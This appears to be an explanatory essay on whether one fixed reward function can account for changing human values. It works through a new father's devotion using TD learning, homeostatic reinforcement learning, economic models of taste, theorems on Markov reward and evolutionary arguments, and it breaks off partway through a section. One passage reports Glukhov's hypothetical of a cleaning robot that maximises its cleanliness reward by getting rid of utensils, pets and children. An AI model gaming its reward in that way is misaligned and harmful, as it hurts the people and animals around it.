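# Can a fixed reward function explain how human values change?

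## What does the objection say, and what does it assume about reward?

Reinforcement learning is the study of how an agent can learn, by trial and error, to obtain more of a numerical signal called reward. Computer scientists use it to train programs and robots, and psychologists and neuroscientists use it to model how animals and people learn what to do. In the standard version, the rule that determines the reward stays the same while the agent learns. But people change what they care about, sometimes drastically, and critics doubt that a fixed rule could explain this.

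A man has never been interested in children. He finds his friends' toddlers tedious and tends to leave early when they are around. At thirty-six he has a daughter. A year later he gets up for her at four in the morning without much resentment, has dropped a hobby he used to call essential, and would run into traffic to save her. Such changes are not rare. If his brain learns from reward by a rule that was in place before he was born, what in that rule could have produced the change? It cannot have contained a description of his daughter, who did not exist yet. If it simply made children rewarding, his earlier lack of interest still needs explaining.

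### Reward and value

In reinforcement learning, "reward" and "value" mean different things, though they are near-synonyms in everyday English. Much of the dispute depends on this difference.

Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, sets out the usual formal picture before departing from it. The state, s, is the situation the agent is in. An action, a, is something it can do there, and its policy is its way of choosing actions. The reward function assigns a number to each state (in some versions, to each pairing of a state with an action). What the agent tries to maximize is the discounted return, which adds up all the rewards still to come and gives later ones less weight:

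G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward and γ, the discount factor, is at least 0 and less than 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts in full if it comes next and as 0.81 if it comes two steps after that. The value of a state is the average return the agent would get from there by following its policy. The agent does not know this value, so it has to learn an estimate, V(s), which is called its value function.

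A state can therefore have a high value and no reward at all. In *Reinforcement learning*, the philosopher Julia Haas gives the example of making coffee. Drinking the cup may be worthwhile in itself and grinding the beans almost certainly is not, but grinding still has value because it leads to the cup.

The best-known way of learning these estimates is temporal-difference learning. After each step the agent corrects its estimate for the state it has just left:

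V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The term in brackets is the prediction error, the difference between the value the agent expected, V(s), and its updated estimate, which is the reward r it just received plus the discounted value of the new state s′. The learning rate α sets how much of the error the agent corrects at once. Haas illustrates the idea with a weather forecast. If the chance of rain on Saturday looks like 90 percent on Monday and 60 percent on Tuesday, a forecaster can lower Monday's estimate without waiting for Saturday.

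In an example from *Evidentialism about Reward* (de Font-Reaulx, 2026), a mouse hears a sound and then gets a piece of cheese with a reward of 1. Let α be 0.5, and let the episode end with the cheese, so V(s′) is 0. The mouse starts with no expectations about the sound. It gets the cheese on three trials, and on the fourth the experimenter withholds it.

| Trial | Reward | Value of the sound before | Prediction error | Value of the sound after |
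|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.875 | −0.875 | 0.4375 |

The sound at first had no value to the mouse, then came to be worth almost as much as cheese, and then lost half its value in one disappointing trial. Its value changed even though the reward function stayed fixed at 1 for cheese and 0 for no cheese. The example is relevant to real brains because, as Haas recounts, neuroscientists in the 1990s found that the firing of dopamine neurons closely follows the prediction error.

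The change in the new father's valuations therefore doesn't prove that his reward function changed. He may value his daughter roughly as the mouse values the sound. But the example also poses some difficulty for anyone defending a fixed reward function. The sound mattered to the mouse only as a sign of cheese, and its value would fall close to zero after a few more trials without any. A father whose baby has colic and screams for a week does not usually stop loving her that quickly.

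The theory's most ambitious claim about goals is the reward hypothesis, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton published in 2004. According to the hypothesis, one can adequately describe any goal or purpose as maximizing the expected sum over time of a single number that the agent receives. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) distinguish it from a later and bolder thesis, "reward is enough", on which intelligence and all its abilities serve the maximization of reward. They also work out which conditions a set of preferences must meet before a reward function can express it. Those conditions exclude, for instance, goals whose values nobody can compare, a limitation that *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) says researchers should keep in mind.

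The objection is aimed at the claim that one reward function, in place from the start, accounts for a man's values at both thirty and forty once his learning is taken into account. This claim is easy to confuse with Sutton's hypothesis, but it goes further. Sutton's hypothesis is that for any goals there is some reward function that fits them. Someone could accept that and still think that the function that fits the man at thirty is different from the one that fits him at forty.

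### Fitness, innate reward and learned values

Three things can each pass for what a person is "really" after, and they sit at different levels.

Fitness is success in passing on genes. Natural selection favours it, but no animal's nervous system measures it or receives it as a signal. The innate reward function is the inborn part of the brain that makes pain bad, and makes food good when one is hungry. *We need a field of Reward Function Design* states that the human brain has such a function, and criticises neuroscientists and the writers of reinforcement learning textbooks for putting far more work into how learning uses rewards than into what the rewards are for. Learned values are the things a person has come to care about through experience, such as a daughter or a football club. *Value Internalization* (2024) makes a similar distinction between rewards, which natural selection has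 probably shaped, and values, which people acquire through social and cultural learning.

Something can easily be true at one level and false at another. An adoptive father may be just as devoted as the man in the example, though he passes on none of his genes through his daughter.

Researchers disagree about what the word "reward" refers to, so they often misunderstand one another. De Font-Reaulx separates two camps. Nativists reserve the word for innate signals from things like food, sex and bodily harm. Defenders of the goal-based view apply it to achieving goals a person has acquired, such as proving a theorem or seeing one's children flourish. *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning* (2025) fits the goal-based view. In its model, people hold a new goal in working memory and immediately treat reaching it as rewarding. If they keep pursuing similar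 goals, they reduce the goal to a simpler test, such as checking whether a picture is purple when all the pictures they are looking for are purple.

If "reward" refers to acquired goals, a person's reward function may change several times in an afternoon, and nativists can accept that. The objection applies only to a fixed *innate* function. But defining reward in terms of acquired goals doesn't solve the problem either, because it leads to what de Font-Reaulx calls a regress. Acquiring a goal looks like a kind of learning, and learning needs something to aim at. If learning aims at goals, something else has to explain how the first goals were acquired.

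Wants also change with the condition of the body, not only through changes in learned values like the mouse's. Bread is more appealing before lunch than after it, even though the eater has learned nothing in between. Modellers usually handle this by including hunger in the state.

The reward machinery itself can also change. At puberty, people who had no interest in sexual attraction start to find it absorbing, and rewards from other people hardly explain the change. Pregnancy and caring for an infant also bring hormonal changes, which may similarly make the sight and smell of a baby more rewarding. We could call the result a new reward function or the old one with hormones among its inputs. The choice is partly a matter of convention, and the biology is the same under either description.

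Finally, people can change what they want by thinking. Someone reads an argument about the treatment of pigs and stops wanting pork, without ever having had a bad meal of it. De Font-Reaulx gives a simpler example, in which a person wants a donut, reads that it has 600 calories, and wants it less. In both cases the desire changes without the person eating anything, so no reward from eating has corrected their estimate of the food's value. A defender of a fixed reward function can explain the donut case fairly easily, since the reader presumably cared about weight or health already and has only learned a fact. The pork case is harder to explain if the reader had never cared about pigs.

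All of these could contribute to the new father's devotion. He has spent hundreds of hours with the baby asleep on his chest, his hormones may have shifted, and perhaps he also resolved to be less distant than his own father was. His devotion looks the same from outside whichever of them contributed most, so although parenthood illustrates the objection vividly, it is a rather poor test of it.

### Three strengths of the objection

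The simplest form of the objection wrongly claims that a fixed function's outputs cannot change. They can change when the inputs do, just as a person owes more under an unchanged tax code in a year when they earn more.

The published critics who come closest to this objection are more careful. Interconnects' *Reward is not enough* raises the possibility that human reward functions "may never be static", in which case any function researchers find will already be out of date. The essay questions whether such functions are worth looking for, but does not deny that they exist. Glukhov (2022), a reply to the "reward is enough" thesis also titled *Reward is not enough*, calls it impossible to capture all of an entrepreneur's motives in a single reward function. Glukhov also remarks in passing, when discussing crime, that the functions involved are most likely not static, but the main complaint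 is that the theory allows only one number for people's many motives.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* addresses change more directly and calls the assumption of static preferences "unrealistic". It criticizes the practice of fitting AI systems to people's preferences as though they were fixed. Such preferences include many learned values and can change constantly while the innate reward function stays the same.

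A stronger form of the objection concerns love for one person. The father loves his daughter in particular, not children in general or whichever child smiles at him, and he would not accept a more cheerful replacement. No rule fixed before she existed could have picked her out, because the genome cannot contain a description of her. That information has to come from somewhere else.

De Font-Reaulx raises a related problem for nativism, about what love would be if reward did produce it. If people are ultimately maximizing innate reward signals, then love, like science, becomes "merely instrumental", a means to more of the signal. A defender who fully answered the worry about information would still face this problem. De Font-Reaulx's own solution keeps a fixed target, but the target is "basic value", a quantity the mind tries to estimate, rather than the reward signals themselves. Reward signals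 are evidence about basic value, much as light on the retina is evidence about distance. Learning changes only a person's estimate of where to find basic value, which remains the target throughout.

The most radical form of the objection is that a fixed function cannot account for people revising their own ends. Its clearest advocate is the physicist David Deutsch, though *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (Deutsch, 2019) is about thinking and artificial general intelligence rather than the neuroscience of reward. Deutsch argues there that objectives are "ideas like any others", which people create and keep modifying as they think. A chess program searches for moves that lead to a goal it cannot change, whereas a person can learn to win at chess, or decide halfway through to play the most interesting move instead of the winning one, or give up and invent another game. Deutsch writes that people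 in an open society "choose their own rewards, internal as well as external".

Sutton and Haas seem to hold something close to the opposite view. In *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, Taha reports a public conversation from 2023 in which they described motivations as involuntary. For example, a person who likes pizza cannot simply decide to dislike it. That seems right about pizza, but less obviously right about a career or a religion, which people do abandon after thinking them over.

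Deutsch also concedes that the thinking program might be entirely deterministic, with fixed rules governing everything it does, though there could still be no way to prove in advance what it will never think. This narrows the disagreement, because Deutsch can accept fixed underlying rules while rejecting a fixed standard of success. The question for both sides is what standard a person uses to judge a new end. If it is always something the person already cared about, the defender of a fixed reward function has an answer, but if the standard can itself be new, it is hard to see what the original reward function still explains.

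Gershman takes a position somewhere in between. Like Deutsch, Gershman suspects that the search for one ultimate objective is misguided, and builds a model in which the agent chooses its own goals. Reaching the chosen goal gives a reward of 1 and everything else gives 0, so the reward function changes whenever the goal does. The agent seeks pleasant surprises, favouring goals whose true value exceeds its current estimate. Once the estimate has caught up, the goal no longer attracts the agent, which is why someone who has solved a maze seldom wants to walk it again. Yet Gershman grants that any such model can be rewritten as an ordinary one with a larger state, and the formula by which the agent picks its goals stays the same. An agent can apparently choose its own goals while following a fixed rule, which is a problem for the radical objection, although an appetite for surprise explains little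 about why people make changes such as leaving a religion.

Defenders of the fixed function usually appeal to evolution. Natural selection favoured fitness, but an animal could not work out the reproductive consequences of every possible action, a task that Page (2026), in *What AI progress teaches us about human psychology*, calls "absurdly demanding". On this account, animals instead inherited crude rewards that tended to go along with reproductive success, and the ability to learn what leads to those rewards. The father's genome only had to make a few simple things feel good to him, perhaps a warm weight on the chest or a crying baby going quiet in his arms, and he then spent a year with one particular baby who supplied them. If this account is right, it answers the point about information, because the father learns what his daughter is like from being with her, and his genome does not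 need to describe her. It is a much weaker answer to Deutsch, because it explains where a person's first goals come from but not how anyone comes to reject them.

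## Can a fixed function describe values that change?

A fixed function can describe changing values if the state includes whatever makes them change, such as the agent's hunger, age or personal history. Adding these variables to the state is called state augmentation.

An animal may choose water over food in the morning and food over water in the afternoon. If the state s records only what is on offer, the modeller seems to need two reward functions, because the animal responds differently to the same offer. The modeller can use one function by adding to the state a quantity that differs between morning and afternoon, such as the amount of water in the body, w. The state becomes the pair (s, w), and a single function R(s, w) gives the reward for s when body water is w. R stays fixed while w changes, so a complete model also needs a rule for w (drinking raises it and sweating lowers it).

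Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, built a reward function of this kind. They treat the body's condition as a point in space, with one coordinate for each quantity that the body regulates, such as glucose or temperature. The setpoint is the ideal location. The "drive", D, is the distance between the body's condition and the setpoint, and the reward for eating or drinking something is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

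r = D(before) − D(after)

The distance formula has two adjustable exponents. Setting both to 2 gives ordinary straight-line distance, which is enough for an example. If the setpoint is 10 for both food and water, an animal at food 8 and water 5 is short by 2 and 5, so its drive is √(2² + 5²), or about 5.39. A unit of water reduces the drive to √(2² + 4²), about 4.47, for a reward of 0.91. A unit of food reduces it only to √(1² + 5²), about 5.10, for a reward of 0.29.

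| Food and water in the body | Drive | Reward for a unit of food | Reward for a unit of water |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 5 | 5.39 | 0.29 | 0.91 |
| 8 and 10 | 2.00 | 1.00 | −0.24 |

At first the animal prefers water. Once its water reaches 10, it prefers food, and more water would be mildly unpleasant. Its preference has reversed, although it has learned nothing and the function is the same. The animal's shortage of food is still 2, but food has more than tripled in value because thirst no longer suppresses its appetite. Keramati and Gutkin mention similar effects in real animals, in which hunger inhibits sexual behaviour and a shortage of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus.

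There is also a sense in which this animal wants the same thing throughout. If it did not discount future rewards, its total reward would simply be its drive at the start minus its drive at the end, so nearly dying of thirst and then recovering would score as well as staying comfortable. With a discount factor γ below 1, the total becomes

D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

where D₀ is the drive at the start and D₁, D₂ and so on are the drives after each step. The animal gets the most reward by keeping the bracketed sum small, which means staying close to its setpoint. Keramati and Gutkin prove this equivalence for continuous time. (Some rival theories let the setpoint itself move in anticipation of a coming need, in which case it would have to go into the state too.)

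To explain the new father's change in values, a fixed function needs a variable that plays the same role as body water does for the animal. That variable might be a hormone level or the number of hours he has spent with his daughter. A well-known economic model uses past experience in exactly this way.

### Fixed tastes and a growing love of music

In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) propose that economists treat tastes as stable over time and similar between people. They compare tastes to the Rocky Mountains, which "will be there next year, too, and are the same to all men".

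Stigler and Becker use a fixed function to explain an apparent counterexample, that people who hear a lot of good music tend to want more of it. In their account, people enjoy "music appreciation", which they produce from listening time and listening skill. The function that turns appreciation into satisfaction stays the same, but past listening builds skill, so a practised listener gets more appreciation out of an hour than a novice does. Because appreciation then takes less time to produce, people consume more of it.

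In their model, by contrast, each use of heroin reduces the user's capacity for euphoria, so the same dose produces less of it. Someone unwilling to give up much euphoria will take more and more heroin.

Their list of things whose appeal can grow with exposure includes close contact with certain people, along with cigarettes and alcohol. The model is somewhat plausible for the father. After a year he can tell his daughter's hungry cry from her tired one and knows how to make her laugh, so he gets far more from an hour with her than from an hour with a friend's toddler. That would explain his earlier boredom and his attachment to this child in particular. The model is less convincing as an explanation of his willingness to run into traffic. Being good at enjoying someone's company is a reason to want more of it, but the father also wants his daughter to do well when he isn't there to enjoy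 it.

According to an essay in the Mises Institute's Mises Daily, Stigler and Becker define changes of taste out of existence. In ordinary English, somebody who liked chocolate ice cream last year and likes vanilla this year has changed their tastes. This seems fair as a point about words. But Stigler and Becker hold tastes fixed because an economist who may change them at will can explain anything, and they do derive predictions from this restriction. They predict, for example, that a tax on a harmful addictive good should reduce addicts' use only slightly, while a tax on a beneficial one, such as music, should reduce its use considerably. They still concede in their conclusion that their hypothesis is trivial in one way.

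Work on endogenous preferences, meaning preferences that the economy helps to form, poses a more substantial challenge. In *Endogenous Preferences*, Bowles (1998) reviews models and evidence from experimental economics, anthropology, social psychology and other fields, and finds that the way a society organizes its economy appears to shape people's tastes, values and psychological dispositions.

A defender of a fixed reward function could include in the state the institutions someone grew up under. The mathematics allows this, but it would give up much of Stigler and Becker's aim of explaining changes in behaviour by changes in prices and incomes. The influence of institutions also matters in practice, because if markets help create the wants they satisfy, their success in satisfying them is weaker evidence in their favour. Adding upbringing to the state still wouldn't settle whether someone's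 earlier or later preferences should count when the two conflict.

### The charge that the claim is unfalsifiable

If any fact can go into the state, so can the agent's entire past, and then a fixed function can fit almost anything.

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) contains a short proof that shows how a fixed function can describe changing values. For every state, we choose which actions should be optimal, then give those actions a reward of 0 and all others a reward of −1. An agent that maximizes this reward will do exactly what we chose. If each state is a complete history, we can choose whatever a real person did. The father's function gives 0 for leaving early when toddlers were around, up to the day of the birth, then 0 for getting up at four in the morning, and −1 for anything else he could have done. It fits his life perfectly, but a function built the same way would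 have fitted just as well if he had walked out on his family, and neither function helps predict what he will do tomorrow.

So the claim that a person's values come from a fixed function has almost no content until its proponent restricts the function. Keramati and Gutkin describe the same problem in theories of conditioning, which hold that animals seek reward but define reward as what animals seek. Keramati and Gutkin avoid this circularity by defining reward in terms of quantities that a physiologist can measure without observing the animal's choices.

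Keramati and Gutkin also fix the general shape of the function, which leads to predictions that could turn out false. As a helping of food gets larger, its value should rise and then fall, becoming negative if the helping takes the animal far enough past its setpoint. In rival models, reward is the animal's deprivation multiplied by the size of the helping, so the value rises in a straight line. Keramati and Gutkin also predict that an animal offered both will take something that brings it closer to its setpoint before something that takes it further away.

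When a restricted theory fails, its proponents can repair it, and a good repair implies something new. In one experiment that Keramati and Gutkin discuss, thirsty animals had learned to peck a green key for water. The green key then stopped working, and a new yellow key delivered water by mouth to one group and through a tube into the stomach to another. Both routes relieved thirst, so a simple drive-reduction theory implies that both groups should have learned to use the yellow key, but only the group that received water by mouth did. Keramati and Gutkin propose that the brain uses taste and other sensations in the mouth to estimate what the water will do for the body, and calculates the reward from that estimate. This is a good repair because it also implies that animals should reach satiety faster when a larger share of the water comes by mouth.

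Keramati and Gutkin's treatment of overeating is less satisfying. Animals keep eating rich food after they have had enough, which is inconsistent with the original reward function. To account for this, Keramati and Gutkin add a term T to the reward, which is positive for very palatable food and zero for normal food. They have some reason to add it, since there is evidence that very palatable food acts on the brain's opioid and dopamine systems regardless of need. But unless someone measures T independently, it mostly restates the fact that animals overeat tasty food.

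For human values, the most useful restriction is probably on how a person's past can affect reward. It should do so only through a few quantities that build up by a stated rule, as listening skill does in Stigler and Becker's model, and researchers should fit that rule on some people and test it on others. An innate function must also be one that a genome could specify. Suppose someone claims that it rewards only warmth, the smell of an infant and the end of crying, and that the father's devotion comes entirely from learning about these. This claim is testable, because a soldier stationed abroad who becomes devoted to a baby he has seen only in photographs would be evidence against it.

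### "Reward is enough"

The same test helps with *Reward is enough* (2021), in which Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton argue that all of intelligence serves to maximize reward. One of their examples is a kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness. They argue that to maximize that reward, the robot would need perception, memory, language to predict messes from conversation, and enough social intelligence to persuade children to make less mess.

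This is testable as a claim about training. Someone could reward a robot for cleanliness alone and see which abilities it acquires. It is much harder to test as a claim about people or animals, because it doesn't specify their reward function. Silver and colleagues suggest that reproductive success can be seen as one possible reward behind the emergence of natural intelligence, but that proposal about evolution leaves open what signal an individual brain receives.

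Glukhov objects that the robot might maximize cleanliness by getting rid of the utensils, the pets and the children. This is a strong argument against rewarding cleanliness alone, but a weak one against the claim about intelligence, since a robot would need a good deal of perception and planning to do that.

Glukhov also argues from crime, which remains common in parts of rich societies even though a typical criminal's lifetime income is low. This counts against the idea that criminals maximize income, but they could still be maximizing status or excitement. Glukhov anticipates this kind of reply when discussing entrepreneurs, arguing that if a defender combines a sense of calling, personal fulfilment and the surrounding culture into one reward, it becomes impossible to identify what entrepreneurs are maximizing or how they could know they are maximizing it.

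That seems to me the best point in the critique, and I think it is correct about composite rewards that anyone can extend after the fact. It is a weak objection to a function with a short list of measurable inputs, so Glukhov's broader conclusion, that reward maximization is useless as an intellectual framework, goes too far.

### Which goals a reward function can express

The usual way to restrict a reward function is to make it Markov, which means that the reward depends only on the agent's most recent experience and not on anything earlier. Bowling and colleagues worked out exactly which goals such a function can express. They represent a goal as a set of preferences over possible histories (sequences of observations and actions) and over gambles between histories. Their Markov Reward Theorem states that a Markov reward function can reproduce these preferences if and only if they satisfy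 five axioms:

1. **Completeness.** Given any two prospects, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent. Being equally happy with an apple and a banana is allowed, but having no view about how they compare is not.
2. **Transitivity.** If the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C.
3. **Independence.** Mixing the same third option into two prospects doesn't change which is better. If you prefer an apple to a banana, you should also prefer a coin that pays an apple on heads and chocolate on tails to one that pays a banana on heads and chocolate on tails.
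4. **Continuity.** If A is best, C is worst and B is in between, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
5. **Temporal γ-indifference.** Putting the same event in front of two histories multiplies the difference in their worth by a factor between 0 and 1, which depends only on that event.

When all five hold, the worth u of a history that begins with event t and continues with h is

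u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

so each event contributes its own reward and discounts everything after it. Unlike the γ in the previous section, this discount can vary from one event to another.

The first four axioms are von Neumann and Morgenstern's standard conditions for expected utility in economics. They alone guarantee a history-based reward function, in which the reward for each step is the amount it adds to the worth of the history so far. Bowling and colleagues point out that an agent with limited memory may be unable to compute such a reward.

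Augmenting the state can repair the violations of the fifth axiom that seem to occur when people's values change. The factor γ(t) is never negative, so an event can reduce or remove the difference between two continuations but cannot reverse their order. Yet the man in our example preferred an evening out to an evening with a toddler before he became a father, and the evening with the toddler afterwards. If the description of each evening includes whether he is a father at the time, an evening with a toddler as a father is a different experience from the same evening as a childless man, and the two rankings no longer conflict. The thirsty animal is a similar case.

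*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) considers three ways of specifying a task: as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories. It proves that each way allows tasks that no Markov reward can express. One such task is to always move in the same direction on a grid, when the state records only the agent's position. Another is to take a different action in each of two states.

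An everyday version of the two-state task is to have coffee once a day, in the morning or the evening but not both. If morning coffee is worth a, evening coffee b, and no coffee 0, then a and b must both be positive for one coffee to beat none. But then having both is worth a + b, which is more than either alone. No choice of numbers works if the state is only the time of day. The problem disappears if the state also records whether the person has already had coffee.

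Abel and colleagues generated tasks at random in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. Under nearly every setting they tried, some of the tasks had no Markov reward. They also proved that a task can have a suitable reward function in each of several environments, yet have no single function that works in all of them. This matters for innate rewards because an animal is born with one reward function and may have to use it in surroundings quite unlike its ancestors'.

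### Foraging within a risk budget

Adding information to the state can make the fifth axiom hold, but it may not do the same for the others. Hamidi and Deacon (2026) argue in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* that the goals of living things violate two of those others, completeness and independence.

Hamidi and Deacon's case against completeness starts from the variety evolution produces. Grass and grasshoppers live in different ways, and there is no fact about which is better. They argue that organisms persist and reproduce well enough to get by, and that this standard does not rank every outcome against every other.

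I doubt that comparing grasshoppers with grass shows that preferences are incomplete. Completeness concerns options that one agent might compare, and no grasshopper has to choose between being a grasshopper and being grass. A better example is a person's choice between a career in law and a career in music. Someone who was merely indifferent would choose whichever job came with a small bonus, but many people would stay just as undecided after the bonus was added. Adding facts to the state doesn't help, since a person can know all the facts and still have no ranking.

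But the example may be compatible with an *innate* reward function. If the brain assigns each outcome a single number, any two outcomes can be compared by their numbers. The incomparability would then lie in what the person has learned to care about and how they judge it.

The case against independence is stronger. Hamidi and Deacon describe an animal that tries to gather food while keeping its risk within a survival budget. Suppose, for example, that a day of foraging brings in 10 units of food with a 4 percent chance of death, staying in the burrow brings in none and carries no risk, and the animal's budget allows a 2 percent chance of death.

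| Policy for the day | Expected food | Chance of death | Within budget? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the burrow | 0 | 0% | Yes |
| Forage | 10 | 4% | No |
| Toss a coin between the two | 5 | 2% | Yes |

The animal prefers staying to foraging, because foraging breaks the budget. By independence, it should then rank staying at least as high as a coin toss between foraging and staying. But it prefers the coin toss, which is within the budget and brings in food. Its preferences also violate continuity. It ranks a one-quarter chance of foraging below the coin toss and above certain foraging, so some mixture of the coin toss and certain foraging should be exactly as good as the one-quarter chance. No such mixture exists, because adding any chance of certain foraging to the coin toss breaks the budget.

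No fixed reward function can make the coin toss the animal's unique best policy. The toss is worth the average of the rewards for foraging and staying, which cannot exceed the higher of the two. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* gives the similar example of rock-paper-scissors, where no Markov reward makes playing each move with equal probability the only optimal policy.

How much of this can the state absorb? Hamidi and Deacon accept that it can absorb a good deal. Having many drives is no obstacle, because a function like Keramati and Gutkin's combines them into one number, and weights that depend on context can go into the state. (Their closing discussion attributes the failure of independence to preferences that shift with context and internal state, which by their own account would be harmless.)

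The state can also track a limit that the animal uses up over time. Suppose the animal is limited to one trip every two days. If the state records whether it went out yesterday, the function can give 10 for a trip and −100 for a trip on two days running. The animal will then go out every other day, with the same average food and risk as the coin-tosser. In a similar example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent that strongly dislikes variation in its total receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses between 0 and 1. It will choose the opposite of what it received, and a fixed reward can produce this behaviour once the state includes the first amount.

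The state cannot capture a limit on the probability that the animal forages on a single day. By evening the animal has either foraged or stayed in, and nothing is left for a state to record about how likely the other choice was. Any violation of independence can be explained away by redescribing the outcomes, for example by treating foraging after a coin toss as a different outcome from foraging without one and rewarding the toss. But if such redescription is always allowed, the claim becomes empty again.

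The argument therefore depends on whether animals have goals of this form. Hamidi and Deacon infer that they do from the lethal limits on physiological quantities. But a lethal body temperature is an outcome, and a fixed function can make that outcome extremely bad without an upper limit on any probability. It can also make the animal cautious without one. In Keramati and Gutkin's model, setting one exponent to 4 and the other to 2 makes the drive for a single need equal to the square of the shortfall. A steady shortfall of 2 then gives a drive of 4, whereas an even chance of a shortfall of 0 or 4 gives an average drive of 8, so the animal avoids the gamble.

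The experimental evidence that Hamidi and Deacon cite favours several rewards over one, but it doesn't address whether rewards change. For example, individual dopamine neurons carry different error signals, and simulated agents with several competing "selves" outperform agents with a single reward in complex, changing environments. Miura's *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) studies the use of several rewards formally. Bowling and colleagues agree that several rewards can express more than a single reward can, but violate at least one of the axioms. If people turned out to have several fixed rewards, that would count against Sutton's hypothesis but not against the idea of an unchanging innate reward system.

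### Search without an objective

Hamidi and Deacon make a more radical proposal, which comes closer to Deutsch's worry about people who revise their own ends. They argue that two processes drive adaptation. One improves performance on a given objective, and the other generates variety without an objective. They think reinforcement learning leaves out the second.

The three mechanisms proposed for this second engine come from research on open-ended evolution. Organisms move into new niches to escape competition. They change their environment, which then changes what works there. And they only have to meet a minimal criterion, survival, with no added benefit for doing better. Computer programs built on these ideas look for solutions that differ from those already found, instead of solutions closer to a target.

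Evolution normally works across generations, but Hamidi and Deacon draw on theories in which patterns of activity copy themselves, vary and compete inside a single brain. They suggest that reward functions could compete in this way too. A person might then acquire a new end much as a lineage acquires a new way of life, by trying out a variant that turns out to be viable. This would fit some changes in human values rather well. For example, people drift into a hobby or a religious community they weren't looking for, and stay because life there is good enough.

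A modeller could still describe such a brain with fixed rules by putting all the competing reward functions into the state. But this fixes the rule for how reward functions change, not the reward function itself, so a defender who relied on it would concede most of the objection. The defender could instead call the minimal criterion the fixed objective, but that function gives 1 to every viable way of life and 0 to the rest. It scores a devoted father and a contented bachelor the same, so it cannot explain how a man changed from one into the other.

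There is not yet much evidence that human values change in this way. Hamidi and Deacon call their reframing largely conceptual and say they have not shown how a Darwinian process would start in the brain. Their criticism of the homeostatic account is stronger. Keramati and Gutkin's animal starts with its setpoints and drive function already in place, and the theory depends on evolution having supplied them. Hamidi and Deacon want to start further back, with the thermodynamics of the first things that maintained and copied themselves. But an explanation of why a man comes to love his daughter probably doesn't need to go back further than evolution.

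## Why would evolution build in rewards that differ from reproductive success?

Natural selection favours animals that leave descendants, but a built-in reward for leaving descendants would come too late to teach an animal much. In an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), an animal eats sugary food in autumn, stores the sugar as fat, lives on the fat through the winter, mates in spring and has young in summer. If the birth comes 300 days after the meal and the animal discounts future rewards by 1 percent a day, then at the time of the meal the birth counts for only about 5 percent of its full value (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The animal also does thousands of other things in those 300 days, and it won't have enough litters in its life to find out which of them helped. A sweet taste avoids both problems because it comes immediately, every time the animal eats sugar.

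The animal also couldn't easily work out in advance how its actions would affect its fitness. Page makes this point and also considers the opposite design, in which an animal inherits an instruction for every situation. No list of instructions could be long enough, because situations differ in countless details and some of those details change which action is best. Page compares such an agent to the characters in old video games, which seem intelligent until something happens that the programmers didn't anticipate.

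An inherited reward avoids both problems. Genes make apples taste good, and the animal works out how to get apples. Astral Codex Ten's *Willpower, Human and Machine* gives the example of a slice of Swiss cheese. Evolution supplied the hunger, and the author worked out that opening the fridge would satisfy it.

Humans can think about reproduction explicitly, and Yudkowsky accepts that a creature could in principle care about nothing else. It would eat because it understood that starving would stop it from reproducing, and it would have no interest in condoms. He thinks people aren't like this mainly because animals had been learning from rewards for millions of years before any could plan as humans do. When planning evolved, animals used it to pursue the rewards they already had, which took a much smaller change to the brain than replacing those rewards.

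Until the twentieth century, people also had no concept of inclusive fitness, which counts the genes a person passes on through relatives as well as offspring. This can explain at most part of why the rewards are indirect, because people understood what grandchildren were long before then, and an overriding desire for grandchildren would have matched fitness much more closely than a taste for sugar does. The indirect rewards must have had some advantage.

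### Judging a reward by the fitness it produces

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, give a precise way to compare rewards. They start with a learning agent, a set R of reward functions it could have, and a range of environments it might be born into, some more likely than others. The agent gets one of these functions, r, and a randomly drawn environment. It learns from r for its whole life, which produces a history, h, of everything it observed and did. A fitness function, F, then scores that history. The optimal reward function, r*, is the one with the highest average score:

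r* = arg max E[F(h)], over every r in R

E is the average over environments and over chance events during the agent's life, and "arg max" selects the r that makes this average largest. The agent never observes F and tries only to get more of r.

The definition takes account of how the agent learns, so a slow learner and a fast one may need different rewards in the same environment. If R includes a function that rewards fitness directly, r* can't do worse than that function on average. Singh and colleagues ran simulations to see whether r* does better.

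In the Hungry-Thirsty experiment, an agent lives for 75,000 steps on a 6×6 grid divided into four rooms by walls with gaps. One corner always has food and another always has water, with the two corners chosen at random for each life. The agent can move, eat or drink. Eating stops its hunger for one step, and every step without hunger adds 1 to its fitness. Drinking adds nothing to fitness, but eating fails when the agent is thirsty. After a drink, thirst returns with a probability of 0.1 at each step, so a drink lasts about ten steps.

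Singh and colleagues tested 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned a number between −1 and 1 to every combination of hunger and thirst. This was the best one:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent is hungry almost all the time, so the rewards it gets while hungry matter most. When it is hungry, thirst lowers its reward by another 0.04 per step. Every function that beat the best fitness-based one (which could distinguish only between hungry and not hungry) included some penalty for thirst. Only a narrow range of penalties helped, and 0.04 worked best. Other functions kept the agent free of thirst far more of the time, but they made this so rewarding that the agent didn't eat often enough.

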